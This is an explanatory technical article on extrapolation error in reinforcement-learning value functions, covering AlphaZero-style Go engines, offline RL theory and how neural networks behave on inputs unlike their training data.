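# Extrapolation error: what learned value functions say about states missing from their training data

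## Value functions, training data and game engines

A value function estimates how much reward a decision-maker will collect from a given situation onward. Programs that play games or control machines often learn such a function from recorded experience. The learned function returns a number for every situation, but the number can be badly wrong for situations unlike any in the record. Researchers call this mistake extrapolation error. Most terms for discussing it come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its actions, and a few come from game theory.

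### States, policies and values

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At each step the environment is in some *state* s, the learner takes an *action* a, and the environment produces a *reward* r (a number) and a new state s′. In a board game the state is the position and the action is a move. A *policy*, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from some step to the end of the episode, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) sets γ to 1 for board games and makes the reward 0 until the game ends, when it becomes +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, so the return from any position is the final result.

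There are two value functions. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the policy π makes every choice from there on. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the learner takes action a first and follows π afterwards. The Bellman equation ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V(s′)

Here R is the reward for the action that the policy picks, P is the probability that this action leads to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. In Go or chess, a move leads to exactly one position, so the sum has a single term.

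For a small task, a program can store V in a table with one entry per state. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate of roughly 10¹⁷² possible states for Go, which is too many for a table, so a neural network replaces it. The network has far fewer adjustable weights than there are states, so a change that improves its output for one position also shifts its output for many others. This sharing lets the network give a sensible value to a position that was not in its training data. It also means that the network returns a value whether or not the position resembles any in that data.

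### Two kinds of training target

To train V, a program needs a target for each state in the data: a number toward which the training step moves the current estimate. An *outcome target* is the return that actually followed in the recorded episode. Some authors call it a Monte Carlo target. A *bootstrapped target* is r + γV(s′), the next reward plus the network's own current estimate for the next state. The update rule that Plaat gives for bootstrapping is

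V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where α, the learning rate, sets how far the estimate moves.

Take an episode of three steps through states A, B and C that ends in a win, with rewards 0, 0 and +1 and with γ = 1. Suppose the current estimates are 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B and −0.4 for C, and let α be one half. A single round of updates, all computed from the old estimates, gives these numbers:

| State | Estimate before | Bootstrapped target | Estimate after | Outcome target | Estimate after |
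|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.75 |
| C | −0.4 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

Although the episode ended in a win, bootstrapping lowers B's value from 0.5 to 0.05, because the target for B contains the mistaken estimate for C. In this example the error is temporary. If the program replays the same episode many times, C's value rises toward 1, followed by B's and then A's. But this correction requires the data to include C and the actual reward that followed it.

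Outcome targets, however, are noisy. If a player reaches C with a winning position and then loses through a blunder, all three states receive a target of −1, although the mistake came after all of them. It takes many games to average out such accidents. A bootstrapped target is less noisy. If a hundred other episodes have passed through C and made its value estimate accurate, B's target uses that estimate, and one blunder after C barely changes it.

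Q also has a bootstrapped target. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the target for Q(s, a) is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is taken over every action a′ available in the next state s′, regardless of which action the recorded episode contains.

### Where the data come from

The *behaviour policy* is the policy that chose the actions while the data were collected. The resulting *dataset* consists of steps, each containing a state, an action, a reward and a next state. The learner can often add to the data by trying out actions, but in *offline* reinforcement learning it cannot. Plaat gives medical records as a typical case, since nobody can go back and treat past patients differently.

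Plaat also gives the example of a newcomer to a neighbourhood who finds one route to the supermarket and sticks to it. If those walks were logged, the newcomer's habit would be the behaviour policy. A turn the newcomer never took at a corner on the route would be an *unseen action*, because the log would include the corner but not that turn. A street the newcomer never walked on would be an *unseen state*.

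*Coverage* is how well the data represent the states and actions that a given policy or opponent would reach. The log of walks covers the usual route completely but a shortcut through the park hardly at all, so "good coverage" means little unless the policy is specified. The size of a data set is also a poor guide to its coverage, because a thousand more walks along the same streets would not improve it.

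In board games, unseen actions and unseen states are harder to separate. The rules determine which position follows each move, so a program that has only V can still judge an untried move by evaluating the resulting position. That position may also be missing from the data, or it may be present, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position.

### Games against an opponent

In a *two-player zero-sum game*, one player's gain is the other's loss. The *minimax value* is the best expected result that a player can guarantee against any opponent. For a game like Go, in which both players see the whole board, one could in principle find it by working backwards from finished games. A position where the first player moves takes the highest value among the positions that can follow it, and a position where the second player moves takes the lowest.

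A *best response* to a policy is a policy that does best against it. If each player's policy is a best response to the other's, the pair is a *Nash equilibrium*, and neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Wang and colleagues define a policy's *exploitability* as the amount by which the payoff of a best response to it exceeds the minimax value.

In rock-paper-scissors, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1, the minimax value is 0 and the equilibrium policy plays each option a third of the time. Someone who always plays rock loses every round to an opponent who always plays paper, so their exploitability is 1. Someone who plays rock half the time and the other two options a quarter each loses half the rounds to the same opponent and wins a quarter. They lose an average of 0.25 points per round, which is their exploitability.

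Exploitability is a worst-case measure, so a Go program could beat every professional alive and still be highly exploitable if some unusual opponent beat it reliably. Go is too large for anyone to compute a program's exploitability exactly, but any opponent that beats the program gives a lower bound. Wang and colleagues use the opponents they train to find such bounds.

### How AlphaZero learns

Working backwards through all of Go is impossible, so strong engines combine learned estimates with a limited search. Most of them are modelled on AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). AlphaZero's neural network takes a position s and produces two outputs, (p, v) = f(s). The output p lists a probability for each legal move, and v is a single number that estimates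 the final result. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) calls the parts of the network that compute them the *policy head* and the *value head*. Both heads take their input from the same shared layers.

Training starts from random weights and uses no human games. The engine plays against itself, which gives the method its name, *self-play*. Before every move, for whichever side, it runs a Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each pass starts at the current position and walks down the tree, choosing at every step the move m with the highest score:

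score(m) = average value of m + k · p(m) · √N / (1 + n(m))

The average value is the mean of the value head's estimates over all positions examined so far beneath m. The count n(m) is the number of those positions, N is the sum of these counts over all available moves, and k is a constant. On the opponent's turns, the search subtracts the second term and picks the lowest score. When the search reaches a position outside the existing tree, the network evaluates it, and the search adds that estimate to the averages for the moves that led there. If the game is over, the search adds the true result instead.

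Both heads therefore guide the search. The second term of the score favours moves that the policy head rates highly and the search has rarely tried. Suppose k is 1 and the search has examined 100 positions. An untried move that the policy head gives a probability of 0.1 gets a bonus of 1. A move with a probability of 0.001 gets a bonus of only 0.01, so the search may not try it for a long time.

Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*, the number of positions the engine examines before each move, as Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) do in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* At one visit, the engine does not look ahead and plays straight from its policy head. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in training. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, compare the policy head to a player's intuition and the search to playing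 out lines in one's head.

After the search, the engine chooses its move according to how the visits fell, and the game goes on. A finished game yields a result z: +1, 0 or −1. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights in small steps, then reduces this loss on positions from the games:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term trains the value head to predict the game's result. If v was 0.8 and the player went on to win, the term is 0.04; after a loss it is 3.24. Because the term is a squared error, the v that minimizes it for a position is the average result of the games that pass through that position. The second term trains the policy head to match π, the search's move probabilities. If 600 of 800 visits went to one move, the target for that move can be 0.75. The third term keeps the weights θ small. The improved network then guides the next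 searches, which produce better games to learn from.

The value head is thus trained to predict how a game between two copies of the same engine ended, so v estimates the result against an opponent that plays much as the engine does, which need not equal the minimax value. In the chess training run that McGrath and colleagues describe, however, the engine had to play only 20% of its games to the end. In the other 80%, it resigned as soon as its value estimate put its expected score at 5% or less, so the recorded result of any game it resigned depended partly on the network's own estimate.

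The same run drew its training positions from a buffer of the most recent million and gave the self-play engine fresh weights every 1,000 training steps. It also added random noise to the policy head's probabilities to make the games more varied. For Go, Silver and colleagues report 21 million training games. Even at 400 moves a game, that makes fewer than ten billion positions, a tiny fraction of 10¹⁷², so nearly every position that could arise is literally an unseen state. An engine's strength must therefore come from generalising, and its coverage is better judged by whether the data included positions of the relevant kind.

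Silver and colleagues argue that search should reduce the effect of the network's mistakes. Older chess programs passed the single best or worst evaluation up the tree, and with it the largest error. AlphaZero averages over many evaluations, so errors tend to cancel. This works only if some evaluations are too high and others too low. If the network overrates a whole family of positions, the average over that family will also be too high.

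KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go engine when Wang and colleagues studied it, follows the same loop. Its network has extra heads that predict, for example, who will own each point on the board, but they are used only to speed up training, not to choose moves.

### The rules of Go that matter here

In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19-by-19 grid or passing. Once placed, stones do not move. Stones of the same colour connected along the grid lines, not diagonally, form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the group and removes its stones. Most rule sets forbid a move that would recreate an earlier position.

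Two passes in a row end the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which Wang and colleagues used in a slightly modified form, each player scores a point for each of their own stones on the board and for each empty intersection in a region that borders only their colour. White receives a few extra points for moving second.

A group *lives* if the opponent can never capture it. A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty spaces, called eyes. An attacker would have to fill both to capture the group, but a stone placed on the last empty point of one eye has no liberties while the other eye stays open. A group without two eyes can still survive by connecting to a living group or by capturing the surrounding stones first.

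A *cyclic group* is a connected group that forms a closed ring. In this small example X is Black and O is White:

```
. . . . . . . . .
. O O O O O O O .
. O X X X X X O .
. O X a O O X O .
. O X O . O X O .
. O X O O O X O .
. O X X X X X O .
. O O O O O O O .
. . . . . . . . .
```

Black's ring of sixteen stones surrounds a White group, and White has closed a second wall around the outside. This leaves the ring one liberty, the point marked a, where White can play to capture all sixteen stones. Black cannot save the ring by playing at a, because that would fill its own last liberty while White's inner group still has the empty point in the centre.

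On a full board such rings are larger and less regular, and they take many moves to build. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* describes the usual order: one player forms the inner group, the opponent surrounds it, and the first player then encircles the surrounding stones. Wang and colleagues trained a program, the *adversary*, that beats a superhuman version of KataGo, the *victim*, by luring it into this shape. Gleave and colleagues note that these positions rarely occur in human games. But KataGo learned from games against itself, so their rarity in human games does not show how often they appeared in its training data.

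## What extrapolation error is

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) introduced the term "extrapolation error" in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They define it as an error in off-policy value learning caused by a mismatch between the dataset and the states and actions that the current policy would visit. *Off-policy* learning means estimating the value of one policy from data that a different policy collected.

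The mismatch comes from the maximum in the Q-learning target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). If the behaviour policy never took the action with the highest estimate in s′, the target contains an estimate that has never been corrected against a recorded reward. Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) describe such an estimate in *For SALE* as effectively a guess.

Extrapolation error is also called "bootstrapping error", the term Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) use in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*. That name emphasizes how the error gets into the targets of other states. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats "out-of-distribution value error" as a synonym.

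### Three causes

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup attribute the error to absent data, model bias and training mismatch.

The simplest case is *absent data*, where the dataset has no step with action a in state s. The network then estimates the value of that pair by generalising from similar steps, and if there are too few of them, the estimate can be arbitrarily bad.

*Model bias* arises when the same action can lead to different next states. The true value averages over all of these states, but the learner can average only over those in the data. Suppose an action succeeds half the time and gives a reward of 1 when it does. If the data contain three attempts, the chance that all three succeeded is one in eight. In that case the learned value is 1 instead of 0.5, and more training on the same three steps does not correct it. The name is slightly misleading because Q-learning builds no explicit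 model of the environment, but drawing steps from a fixed dataset has the same effect as using a model built from the frequencies in that dataset.

*Training mismatch* can occur even with sufficient data. The training loss averages over recorded steps, so it weights each state-action pair by how often the behaviour policy produced it. Suppose a network can only give two actions the same value. One action has a reward of 1 and appears 990 times in the data, and the other has a reward of 0 and appears 10 times. The squared error is smallest at a value of 0.99, which is off by 0.01 for a policy that repeats the common action and by 0.99 for a policy that prefers the rare one. Giving the rare steps more weight would fix this example but not the problem of absent data, because reweighting cannot reconstruct a pair that is missing altogether, as Kim and Lee (2025) point out in *Frictional Q-Learning*.

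### The exact version for small tasks

When a task is small enough for a table of values, the error has an exact form. Call the true task M. It consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities p_M of moving from one state to the next. From M and a dataset B, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup construct an altered task, M_B, which has the same states and actions but takes its probabilities from the data:

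p_B(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / Σ N(s, a, ·)

N(s, a, s′) is the number of recorded steps from s to s′ by action a, and the sum counts every recorded use of a in s. If the data contain no use of a in s, the fraction is undefined. In M_B, the action then leads to an extra terminal state, s_init, with a reward equal to the initial estimate of Q(s, a), its value in the table before training.

They prove that Q-learning on steps drawn at random from B converges to the optimal value function of M_B, given infinite sampling and the usual conditions on the learning rate. For a recorded pair, the next states appear in exactly the proportions p_B. Q-learning never updates the table entry for an unrecorded pair, so the entry keeps its initial value. This matches the pair's value in M_B, where the action gives a reward equal to that initial value and ends the episode. The algorithm therefore solves M_B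 instead of M.

The extrapolation error of a pair is the true value minus the value in the altered task, for the same policy π:

e(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q_B(s, a)

A negative error means that the learned value is too high. Writing out the Bellman equation for each Q and subtracting gives a recursive equation:

e(s, a) = Σ [p_M(s′ | s, a) − p_B(s′ | s, a)] · [r(s, a, s′) + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q_B(s′, a′)]
  + γ Σ p_M(s′ | s, a) Σ π(a′ | s′) e(s′, a′)

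The outer sums are over next states s′, and the inner sums are over next actions a′. The term π(a′ | s′) is the probability that the policy picks a′ in state s′.

- **p_M − p_B** is the amount by which the data understate the chance of reaching s′. It is zero wherever the recorded frequencies are right.
- **r + γ Σ π Q_B** is what reaching s′ appears to be worth: the reward on the way plus the discounted learned value from there on. Because this multiplies the difference in probabilities, a wrong frequency does little harm if all the next states appear about equally good.
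- **The second line** is inherited error. A pair with perfect records still has a wrong value if the pairs that follow it do. The true probabilities p_M weight this average, since they determine where the policy really ends up.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup measure the error for a whole policy π by averaging the size of e over the pairs that π visits. This average is zero for every reward function if and only if p_B equals p_M at all of those pairs. One recorded step per pair is enough to meet this condition in a deterministic task, but a stochastic task may require infinitely many. Because the condition applies only to the pairs that π visits, evaluations from the same dataset can be perfect for one policy and very bad for another.

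### An action that nobody tried

In this example, a state s has two actions, each of which ends the episode. Action a is in the data with a reward of 1, while action b is missing and would give a reward of 0. Both actions' entries in the value table start at 5.

| Action | In the data | True value | Initial estimate | Learned value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| b | no | 0 | 5 | 5 | −5 |

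The recursive equation also gives −5. In M, action b ends the episode with a reward of 0, which contributes (1 − 0) · 0. In M_B, it leads to s_init with a reward of 5, which contributes (0 − 1) · 5. The episode ends in both cases, so there is no error to inherit from later states.

The greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, picks b and gets 0 when it could have gotten 1. The training loss does not reveal this mistake. It is zero because the only recorded pair is (s, a), whose estimate matches its target exactly.

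Suppose an earlier state has a single recorded action, which gives no reward and leads to s, and γ is 0.9. The records for this action are perfect, but under the greedy policy its learned value is 4.5 and its true value is 0. All of the −4.5 error comes from b.

If the initial estimate for b in the example is 0.5, the error is −0.5 and does no harm, because a still looks better. If b's true reward is 10 and its estimate starts at 0, the error is +10, and the greedy policy takes a and gets 9 points less than it could on every visit. Extrapolation error can therefore be an overestimate or an underestimate, and an underestimate can do more harm.

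If the learner could act, it would try b and discover that its estimate was too high. With a learning rate of one half, three tries would lower the estimate from 5 to 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625, after which a looks better. This is why researchers mostly treat extrapolation error as a problem of offline learning, although it also occurs online. In *For SALE*, Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot while it collected its own data. Each of the robot's actions consists of 8 numbers, and they gave the value network an additional 256 numbers, a learned description of the state and action. In some runs, value estimates then jumped and performance dipped at the same moments. They hypothesize that the larger input makes an untried action look more different from the tried ones. Later experience corrects such jumps online, but an offline learner collects no new experience.

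In a table, the 5 is left over from before training. A method that generalises estimates the value of b from other data, which can fail just as badly. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup show this in an example with two states and two actions, using an older method that estimates a pair's value by averaging over recorded uses of the same action in nearby states. The best policy takes action 1 in state 0, which gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 1, then action 0 in state 1, which gives no reward and leads back to state 0. The dataset contains just these two steps. With γ = 0.9, the method values them correctly, at about 5.26 and 4.74. But it has only one example of each action, so it also assigns 5.26 to action 1 in state 1, where that action gives no reward and leaves the state unchanged. The greedy policy therefore takes action 1 forever and collects a total reward of only 1, even though all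 the data come from optimal play and every recorded pair has the right value.

### Errors that look similar

**Overestimation through a maximum** can occur without missing data. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. The estimates are right on average, but their maximum is +1 unless all ten are low, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt et al., 2015) shows that errors from any source, including randomness in the environment, can push the maximum upward. Extrapolation error can also occur without a maximum. For example, a fixed policy that always takes b has an error of −5, even though no actions are compared.

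Extrapolation error and maximization bias often occur together, because the maximum tends to select the unseen action with the most inflated estimate. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, call this combination "over-estimation from extrapolation". *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) explains that Double Q-learning uses one value function to select the action in the target and another to evaluate it. This reduces maximization bias but can leave extrapolation error unchanged. If both value tables start with 5 for action b and the data never include b, both still have 5 at the end.

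**Ordinary approximation error** occurs on states that the data cover well. The network may be too inflexible to fit them, or training may not have found the best weights. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) attributes a large part of the error in deep Q-learning to the noisy optimisation procedure, and more samples do not remove that part. Checking the estimates on held-back data can detect ordinary approximation error. However, held-back data from the same behaviour policy have the same gaps, so the check cannot detect errors in the estimate for b. Training mismatch is a borderline case because, in the example with 990 and 10 steps, either a better network or a better balance of data would remove the error.

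**Sampling noise** is harder to separate, because the definition of extrapolation error includes model bias, which is sampling noise in the transitions. One useful test is to collect more data in the same way. After a thousand attempts at the action that succeeds half the time, its learned value will be close to 0.5, but if the behaviour policy always takes a, a thousand more episodes will leave the error of b at exactly −5. Kumar and colleagues observed something similar on a simulated running robot, where a larger fixed dataset did not prevent the failure, and they concluded that it was not simple overfitting. The test is less clear-cut if the behaviour policy occasionally takes b. If it does so in one episode in a thousand, a dataset of a hundred episodes will lack b about nine times in ten, while a dataset of ten thousand will almost certainly include it.

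**Uncertainty** is how many different values fit the data, whereas error is the distance between the estimate and the true value. If b's reward really were 5, the data would leave its value just as uncertain, but the error would be zero. A common measure of uncertainty is the disagreement among several networks trained on the same data. Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe methods that rely on this disagreement being larger for unfamiliar actions. It often is, but not reliably, and networks can agree on a wrong value. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup trained groups of 4 and 10 networks on a million steps of expert behaviour, then trained a policy to choose the actions on which the networks agreed most. The policy would have imitated the expert if the networks had agreed most on the recorded actions, but it did not keep to the expert's actions with either group.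 The value estimates did become more stable, and the larger group gave the better measure of uncertainty.

### Hard cases for the definition

An unseen state or action may still have a correct value. If the table entry for b had started at 0, its error would have been 0 without any data. The result about zero error includes the phrase "for every possible reward function" because coverage guarantees a correct value, which otherwise depends on luck or good generalisation. Good generalisation is common. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) distinguishes unseen actions that lie between recorded ones from those that lie outside their range. If the data include motor forces of 0.2 and 0.4, a force of 0.3 has recorded neighbours on both sides. A force of 0.9 is outside the range, so the data don't constrain the estimate there and the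 error can grow without limit. By the same reasoning, the absence of a Go position from the training games is not evidence that an engine misjudges it.

In a deterministic task where values are stored in a table, trying an action once in a state is enough to learn where it leads and what reward it gives. Any remaining error comes from later steps. In a neural network, one step among millions may barely affect the weights, so Gulcehre and colleagues extend their account of extrapolation to rarely observed state-action pairs. Targets based on a game's outcome are also so noisy that a Go position seen in only one game is close to unseen.

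The opposite case is a state that appears thousands of times in the data with the wrong reward. If a faulty sensor logs a reward of 1 where the true reward is 0, the learned value is wrong even though coverage is perfect, and more data from that sensor won't correct it. The tabular definition excludes this error because M and M_B share the same rewards. Some errors at familiar states do count as extrapolation error, however. The state before s had complete records but an error of −4.5, because its bootstrapped target included the value of b.

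In games, whether a value prediction is an extrapolation error can depend on whose play the value is supposed to describe. Suppose both sides in self-play overlook the same refutation, so that the player to move wins 90% of games from some position. A value head that predicts a 90% chance of winning is correct for self-play but badly wrong against an opponent who knows the refutation. From the engine's side, the opponent's replies are part of p_M, and the training games recorded the replies of a different opponent.

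### From unseen actions to unseen states

The original definition of extrapolation error concerns an unseen action in a training update. As Levine and colleagues note, offline training evaluates the value function and the policy only at states in the data. Even the next state s′ in a target is a recorded state, so only the action a′ can be new.

Unseen states appear once the policy is in use. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat them as a separate problem and reserve the term extrapolation error for unseen actions. By their definition, the problem exists when the policy has a positive probability of reaching a state in the test environment that has probability zero in the dataset. They list three causes: the policy takes an unseen action, the environment produces a new starting state or a new chance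 outcome, or an outside force disturbs the system, such as wind or a person pushing a robot.

More broadly, extrapolation error is any error in a learned value that comes from a mismatch between the training data and the states and actions being evaluated. The tabular equation already allows this reading, because every action in an unseen state is untried and therefore leads to s_init. However, extending the term to unseen states changes several things.

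After training, an error at an unseen state does not enter any target, so it cannot distort the values of other states, however large it is. It affects only the decisions that depend on it. Those decisions can still make matters worse, because a bad action in an unfamiliar state may lead to even less familiar states.

An opponent also changes how a policy can leave the data. In a deterministic task with a single decision-maker and a dataset of complete episodes, a policy that starts in a recorded state and repeats only recorded actions never leaves the data. A Go engine, however, could play only familiar moves and still face an unfamiliar position after every reply. An AlphaZero-style value head evaluates positions, not moves, so the broader sense of extrapolation error applies to it.

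Unseen states seem to matter a lot in practice. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park and colleagues (2024) trained policies offline on six simulated robot tasks, then continued training them with fresh experience. They measured how far each policy's actions were from an expert's on the training data, on held-back data from the same source, and on the states the policy itself visited. In many of the tasks, the extra experience reduced only the error on the visited states, and this error predicted performance best. These results are indirect evidence about value functions because they measure actions. Park and colleagues add that no method can guarantee accuracy on unseen states without better coverage or further assumptions about the task, because in the worst case an adversary could choose those states.

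## What a neural network outputs where it has no data

In experiments, value networks' outputs for states missing from their training data mostly follow recognisable patterns, which depend on the network and on the kind of unfamiliar input. Each output is a single predicted value, with no estimate of its reliability. The common description of these networks as "confident but arbitrary" in such states is therefore misleading.

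### Linear extrapolation

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants called biases, and applies an *activation function* to the results. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region the output is a linear function of the input, Wx + b. An input that moves away from the data in a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from there the output changes at a constant rate.

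This argument doesn't establish how far from the data the straight part begins, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that it begins almost immediately. They trained ReLU networks on curved functions, then fitted straight lines to the predictions just outside the training range, along directions leading away from the origin, and the lines explained more than 99% of the variation. For two-layer networks, they also proved that the slope approaches its final value at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitely small training steps, but networks of ordinary widths and depths behaved the same way.

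*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case in which a ReLU network learns x² from examples between −3 and 3. The slope at the right-hand edge is about 6, so beyond that edge the network returns roughly 6x − 9. That gives 27 instead of 36 at x = 6, and 171 instead of 900 at x = 30. The error is large but predictable from the trend at the edge of the data.

A network extrapolates correctly when the trend it continues beyond its data happens to be right. Xu and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network learns a linear function correctly everywhere, given enough data covering every direction from the origin. When they restricted some inputs in the training data to positive values, the networks made errors in the missing directions.

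Other activation functions produce other shapes. In the x² example, a network with sigmoid units, which flatten out at both ends, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The shape is harder to predict with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is standard in transformers, because a single GELU unit rises on one side and is flat on the other, and a trained network contains units facing both ways. The GELU network that Rocha and colleagues measured rose on both sides, to about 1,100 and 1,180 at a distance of 200, where the true value is 40,000.

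*Layer normalisation* rescales the numbers inside a layer so that their average and spread stay fixed. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that in an infinitely wide network, one such layer anywhere keeps the expected output within a finite bound for every possible input. In the paper's experiments, ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, which confirms the 2020 result, while networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off. The bound is a worst case and may be far above any output that occurs. Levelling off can also be wrong, as it is for one of the test functions, a straight line.

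In classifiers, linear growth in the scores pushes the predicted probability of one class toward 100%. Suppose the scores for two classes are 0.5x and 0.3x. At x = 10 the gap is 2, and the standard conversion to probabilities gives the leading class 88%. At x = 50 the gap is 10, and the probability is above 99.99%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in almost every direction, under a mild condition on the weights. The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so, as Hein and colleagues point out, it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

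### Reversion to a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that, for high-dimensional inputs such as images and text, a network's predictions often move toward a constant as the inputs become less like the training data. The constant is close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. That guess is the average of the training labels for a network trained with squared error, and the frequency of each class in the training data for a classifier.

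They tested this on eight datasets. For example, they trained networks on photographs of objects and tested them on sketches, or trained on reviews by some Amazon customers and tested on reviews by others. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small classifier to tell it apart from the training set. This classifier scores 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if it separates them perfectly. The higher the score, the closer the networks' predictions came to the constant. The trend held for images and text and for three loss functions.

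Kang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the network's layers process unfamiliar inputs. Each layer passes a set of numbers, its *features*, to the next. After training, a layer's weights respond strongly only to the few combinations of features that training inputs produce. An unfamiliar input produces features that only partly match these combinations, so the weights turn them into smaller numbers. This shrinkage accumulates over the layers until the biases, which are the same for every input, largely determine the output. The researchers calculated what the final layers would return if no signal from the input reached them, and the result closely matched the constant. They also proved parts of this account for a simplified class of ReLU networks.

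One of their experiments resembles value learning. A network predicted the reward for naming each of ten image classes, which was +1 if the class was right and −4 if it was wrong, and the reward for abstaining, which was always 0. The average reward over the data for naming any particular class is 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · (−4) = −3.5. As the researchers added noise to the images, the predicted rewards moved toward −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, and the policy abstained more often. Reverting to the average was safe here because of the reward scheme. If a wrong answer had given a reward of −0.05, the average for naming a class would have been 0.055, and the same tendency would have favoured guessing.

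Reversion and linear extrapolation can both occur because they arise in different networks and on different inputs. Rocha and colleagues restrict the claim of unlimited growth to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation, and they attribute reversion to bounded outputs, normalisation and high-dimensional inputs. However, normalisation cannot be essential to reversion, because Kang and colleagues saw features shrink in networks with and without it. The kind of change to the input probably also matters. Xu and colleagues kept increasing the input values, whereas rotating or blurring a picture changes its content but keeps the pixel values in their usual range.

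Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. When they altered handwritten digits to mislead a classifier, its predictions moved away from the constant. The predictions of a network that estimated people's ages from photographs also moved away from the constant when the researchers added random specks to the faces. The more specks they added, the older the estimates became. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

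### Familiar features in new inputs

If the wrinkle explanation is right, the specked faces were new but produced a familiar feature, and the network gave them the ages that usually go with it. A small example shows how this differs from the other patterns. Suppose the last layer of a value network computes

u = 0.1 + 2A − 2B + 0.02C

from three features A, B and C. In the training data, A is close to 1 when the player to move is winning, and B is close to 1 when that player is losing. C responds to an unusual shape that almost never occurred, so training left its weight near zero.

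| Input | A | B | C | Output u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary winning position | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Linear extrapolation: A far above its usual range | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Reversion: the features fade | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Familiar feature in a new position | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2.2 |

In the last row, the large value of C shows that the position is unusual, but the output is almost the same as for an ordinary winning position. If the unusual shape means the player is losing, that output is badly wrong.

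Research on image recognition supports this view. Many methods detect objects of an unknown category by the absence of familiar features. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue in *COSTARR* that small weights in a trained classifier suppress other features that could have revealed the novelty. Their detector uses the features from before and after these weights are applied, and it outperformed earlier methods on several network architectures. This suggests that trained networks often compute evidence of novelty even when it hardly affects their answer.

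Such errors need not grow with distance from the data. In *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) describe a "familiarity trap", in which a classifier confidently mistakes a new category for a similar known one. They trained classifiers on hundreds of bird species and sorted the unknown species by how closely they were related to the known ones, from near relatives to organisms that are not birds. The near relatives were harder to recognize as unknown. A warning system that flags only strange-looking inputs will therefore miss some of the inputs most likely to produce a confident mistake.

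A network's output on unfamiliar inputs also depends on how those inputs are chosen. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) showed that modern image classifiers give near-certain answers to meaningless images when a search selects images that produce such answers. This is compatible with the results of Kang and colleagues, who mostly measured averages over inputs that nobody had selected to mislead the network. A game opponent who can choose which positions arise can select inputs in a similar way to the search.

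### Whether a value can be confident

In research on classifiers, "confidence" usually means the highest probability the network gives any class. An AlphaZero-style value head returns v, an estimate between −1 and +1 of the game's result for the player to move. If draws are impossible, that player's estimated chance of winning is (1 + v)/2, so v = 0.98 means 99%. KataGo's 99% win predictions in games that it then lost were estimates of this kind. The estimate does not measure how much relevant data the network had.

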